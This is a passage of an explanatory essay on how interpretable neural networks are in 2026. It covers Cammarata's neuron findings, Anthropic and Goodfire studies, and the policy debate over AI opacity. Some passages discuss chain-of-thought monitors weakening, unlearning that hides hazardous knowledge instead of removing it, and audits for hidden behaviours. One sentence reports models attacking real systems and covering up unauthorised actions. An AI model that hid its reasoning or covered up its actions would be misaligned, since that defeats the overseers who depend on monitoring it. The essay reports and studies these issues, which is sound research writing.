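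An institution may also have to give up a more accurate model because it cannot explain it. This would harm the public too, for example when a cruder scorecard rejects people who would have repaid a loan. For credit data and other tables, the evidence suggests that a good interpretable model usually loses little accuracy. A lender that could demonstrate a large loss of accuracy on its own applicants would have a stronger case for changing the law, but under the current Regulation B it would still have to tell each rejected applicant the reasons.

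## How opaque are the models of 2026?

A lender may be unable to explain its network because nobody could, or because nobody has looked closely enough yet. For several years most researchers thought that studying individual neurons would not help much, because so many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they were mistaken and that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models.

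Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and much of the work he criticises is his own. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made mixed neurons famous, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could explain very few of the neurons in a language model. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous mixed neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata and his co-authors took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. When Cammarata returned to the same images for the essay, he looked for a feature they might all share. He concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, because a cat's face and a car seen at an angle both come to a point.

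Other images support this reading. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The response to a pool table is to be expected if the neuron detects a V shape, but not if it detects cats or cars.

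Still, people who look at a set of pictures long enough can usually find some shape they share, so the best test would use pictures chosen after the description was settled. Cammarata also revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. An engineer who switched the neuron off to stop the network from recognising cats would therefore affect its recognition of cars too, however the neuron is labelled.

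Cammarata has stronger evidence from retraining the whole network. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could read almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He now blames faults in the network's design, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look harder to read than they were. Engineers have since changed network designs to help deep layers learn. Cammarata reports that when a network of the same size is trained on the same data with those changes, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

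Cammarata then trained versions of the network that varied 300-fold in size. If superposition caused mixed neurons, a smaller network should store more unrelated things in each neuron, like the two neurons that stored dogs, Texas and music. He found instead that neurons in small networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. This is a fair test of superposition in image networks, though it depends on a person's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

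Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. He and Chris Olah had supposed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination, but he now says that none do.

### Branches of a neuron

Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new triggers during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

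Another neuron, in a leading language model, responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded strings in web addresses and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the web addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr", according to an account quoted in thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

The reason a neuron responds to several things affects how researchers should study it. If the network packs them together arbitrarily, knowing one trigger doesn't help predict the others, and researchers first have to unmix the activations with something like a sparse autoencoder. If the triggers are related, researchers can study the neuron directly.

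The danger is that a determined person can find a relation between almost any two things. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", but if every failure to find a connection were blamed on the observer, no neuron could be evidence of arbitrary mixing. He does allow for neurons that nobody understands. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training also offer a check that depends less on ingenuity. If the neuron's response to "do it yourself" really grew out of its response to "diy", it should respond to "diy" earlier in training.

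### What counts as one job

The essay's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model with 32 billion weights. They describe neuron poles rather than whole neurons. A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations. In most current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. One, the gate, never goes far below zero, but the other can be positive or negative. If the gate is 2, the activation is 6 when the other number is 3 and −6 when it is −3. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running calculation, so −6 has exactly the opposite effect to 6. Quite different texts may produce the two poles.

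Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles rather than neurons makes the model look slightly simpler than it is, because a neuron that responds to cooking at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two poles with one job each. If the poles of each neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole.

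The percentages also depend on how strong an activation must be for the researcher to count it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one function if only strong activations count, and arguably three if they all do. Cammarata acknowledges this, and when he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

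The apparent progress since 2023 is even harder to measure:

| Year | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 90% with one main job |

The main difficulty is that the two studies of GPT-2 XL measured different things. The small sample matters less, since chance would shift a result of 70% from 500 neurons by only about four points either way. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then use that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The 1.7% are the neurons that passed by the project's most generous measure. A neuron like the *Titanic* one could fail that test because its description did not predict the weak activations for steam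 engines, yet still count in 2026 as having one main meaning. A neuron could also fail because GPT-4 had described it badly.

The true share of readable neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 was therefore probably well above 1.7%, and some of the rise to 70% reflects better tools and a looser standard. The jump to 90% also involves a different model. Mowshowitz, who admires the essay, warns that this was not an "apples-to-apples jump".

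Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic, and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had suggested that people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history.

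Cammarata's essay contains a partial answer to Nanda. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept one only because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He cares more about why things share a neuron. This defends his argument against superposition reasonably well, since that argument could be right even if the true figure were 70%. It does less to support the claim that people can now understand most neurons, which depends on what counts as understanding one.

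### Evidence from other researchers

A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by examining what a neuron does instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that is active when the model answers a question about password-cracking software and when it answers one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the word "John" to both answers, because the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John.

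Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata but doesn't confirm his 90%, because the two figures measure different things. The "John" neuron, for example, has a consistent output even though unrelated topics trigger it. The 1% figure should reassure a researcher who wants to know what the neuron does, but not one who wants to use it to detect questions about hacking, because Bible study would also trigger it.

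Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model in the same family. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss in predicting text by only 2.9%. Most of what the neurons contribute therefore comes from a small share of strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe most precisely.

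The researchers next had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, for strong activations.
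- The agents used the descriptions to write new text. Some of it activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because a neuron for Colorado is inactive on almost all random text, so even a rough description would do well. It is much harder to use a wrong description to write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in billions of words of ordinary writing. This test also answers some of the concern about loose standards, because it measures the neuron's response rather than whether a person finds the description satisfying.

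Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They also found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role related to tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly all the time, but someone looking for unusual behaviour would want to know about the second role.

### From labels to explanations

In the loan model, knowing that the one neuron means "both problems at once" is almost enough to explain every score. Correct labels for a million neurons would not explain a language model in the same way, because the model's outputs depend on how its neurons combine. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An inspector who read both labels would see nothing wrong. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, and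 real computations involve far more than two neurons.

The small share of neurons that nobody understands could also matter. A million neurons have two million poles, so if 2% to 4% of the poles are unexplained, there are 40,000 to 80,000 of them. Labelling the rest could not rule out a dangerous behaviour. Describing the neurons also leaves the attention layers unexplained.

Cammarata's answer to the problem of scale is that knowledge of a network accumulates as it does in a crossword, where each solved word helps with the ones that cross it. He thinks mapping a whole network might therefore be easier than finding the parts that matter most. For example, he doubts that researchers should search for a "deception" feature, because deception is probably built from smaller parts that nobody would know to look for. He also suggests that studying neurons in this way might be most of what interpretability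 needs, but calls this "highly speculative."

Researchers have begun to move from labels to explanations of particular behaviours. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of components as the features of a sparse autoencoder. They used this to trace circuits, the chains of components that cause a given output, directly through neurons. Anthropic's earlier method had to train a replacement for the neurons and then add corrections that nobody could interpret. Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons avoids the question of whether the replacement computes its answer in the same way as the original.

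Such circuits can still be long. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until researchers alter many of its neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can read the explanation, but it is a long list of partial contributions, much like the terms in Caruana's hospital-readmission model.

Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen by their labels and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to catch harmful text would therefore do better with a classifier, even if nobody understands how it works. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods,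 and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered.

Shone and Dunlap's most useful finding concerns "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous information. They examined models that were supposed to have forgotten facts about cyberattacks. The models scored lower on questions about the subject, so a tester with black-box access might have concluded that the training had worked. Examining the neurons indicated that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who found the right trigger might be able to bring it back. Shone and Dunlap discovered this by reading part of a network, without needing a full account of how the model works.

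testingthewaters (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, makes the most general objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The writer praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers started trying to reverse-engineer language models to explain harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and perhaps to anticipate it in models that did not yet exist. A description that predicts when a neuron responds to ordinary text may not predict what it does in a situation unlike any in that text. Good test results for a medical model have the same limit.

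### Anthropic changes its aims

Less than two weeks after Shone and Dunlap's posts, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it no longer put most of its effort into explaining networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team's main aim had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how these work together, but that it now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Nanda's team at DeepMind, had described a similar change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

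Researchers are giving up on a complete explanation even as neurons turn out to be easier to read. Such an explanation would have to cover how millions of neurons interact, and Lindsey reports that producing one has proved difficult. Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its working systems on tools that do this, although Lindsey cautions that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

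The change also reflects a new need to investigate incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they cannot wait for a finished theory of the network.

Meanwhile, some models have become harder to understand from the outside. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can do more of its reasoning internally needs to write it down for fewer tasks, which weakens the reassurance that Emmons and colleagues offered in 2025.

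A model can become more opaque in its written reasoning while its neurons become easier to interpret. People who use only the text of that reasoning then lose information, and they include nearly everyone outside the company that made the model. Those who can examine the model's activations have better tools than before.

### How opacity serves both sides of the policy debate

In 2023 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the US President that the black box problem had been solved. It later told a UK House of Lords committee studying large language models the same thing. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often mention the black box, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on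 the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the firm's claim.

Evidence from the time shows that the claim was false. That year Cammarata's project could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model that was already four years old. Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable the neurons were in a language model with only one layer. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic had begun to extract readable features from that small model but was far from explaining the models that companies were selling.

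According to the book's website, interpretability researchers at the leading AI companies publicly rejected the claim. The website is not neutral, since Yudkowsky and Soares cite the opacity of AI as a reason to stop developing it. But the researchers who objected had reason to welcome a real breakthrough in their field.

The statement also confused access with understanding. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, Andreessen Horowitz argued that open-source models give academics a laboratory free of commercial restrictions. That is a good argument for releasing models, because researchers need access to study them, as Goodfire did with the open Qwen models. But releasing a model does not mean that anyone understands it.

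If people came to understand the models, the effect on the case for regulation would be mixed. IBTimes UK suggests that arguments for regulation would weaken, and that is true of the argument that governments should halt AI development because nobody can see what the models are doing. But Amodei opposed compulsory inspections in 2025 because he considered the methods too immature, and better methods would remove that objection. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines developers using something like a near-perfect brain scan to watch for deception while a model is in use. A government could reasonably require such a scan if it existed. A developer would also find it harder to ask "how could we have known?", as Campolo and Crawford put it, if it could have seen the fault.

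Ball wrote this in response to Cammarata's essay and warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what follows. People who discuss the essay often have a stake in whether neurons are readable. Andreessen Horowitz benefits from lighter rules, and Yudkowsky has argued for decades that AI is dangerous. Goodfire, which IBTimes UK reports was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, sells interpretability and gains if customers believe it works. These interests don't determine whether neurons are readable, and other researchers can check that on models with published weights.

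### Which senses of "black box" still fit

The answer differs between a model such as Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, and the leading commercial models:

| Sense of "black box" | Kimi K3 | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can only submit inputs and read outputs | No | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| Nobody could work through the calculation by hand | Yes | Yes |
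| Nobody knows what most of the neurons do | Probably not | Uncertain to outsiders |
| Nobody can fully explain why the model behaves as it does | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Kimi K3's neurons is based on Cammarata's report that he found similar results in models with trillions of weights. testingthewaters points out that outsiders do not know how commercial models are designed, so they cannot tell whether the same techniques would work on them. A bank whose network has only a few hundred neurons, however, could plausibly label all of them and then test how they combine, which would explain a refusal much better than a list of Shapley values.

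Better tools for reading neurons help only the people allowed to use them. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026, including Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI decides what to give the organisations based on what each evaluation needs.
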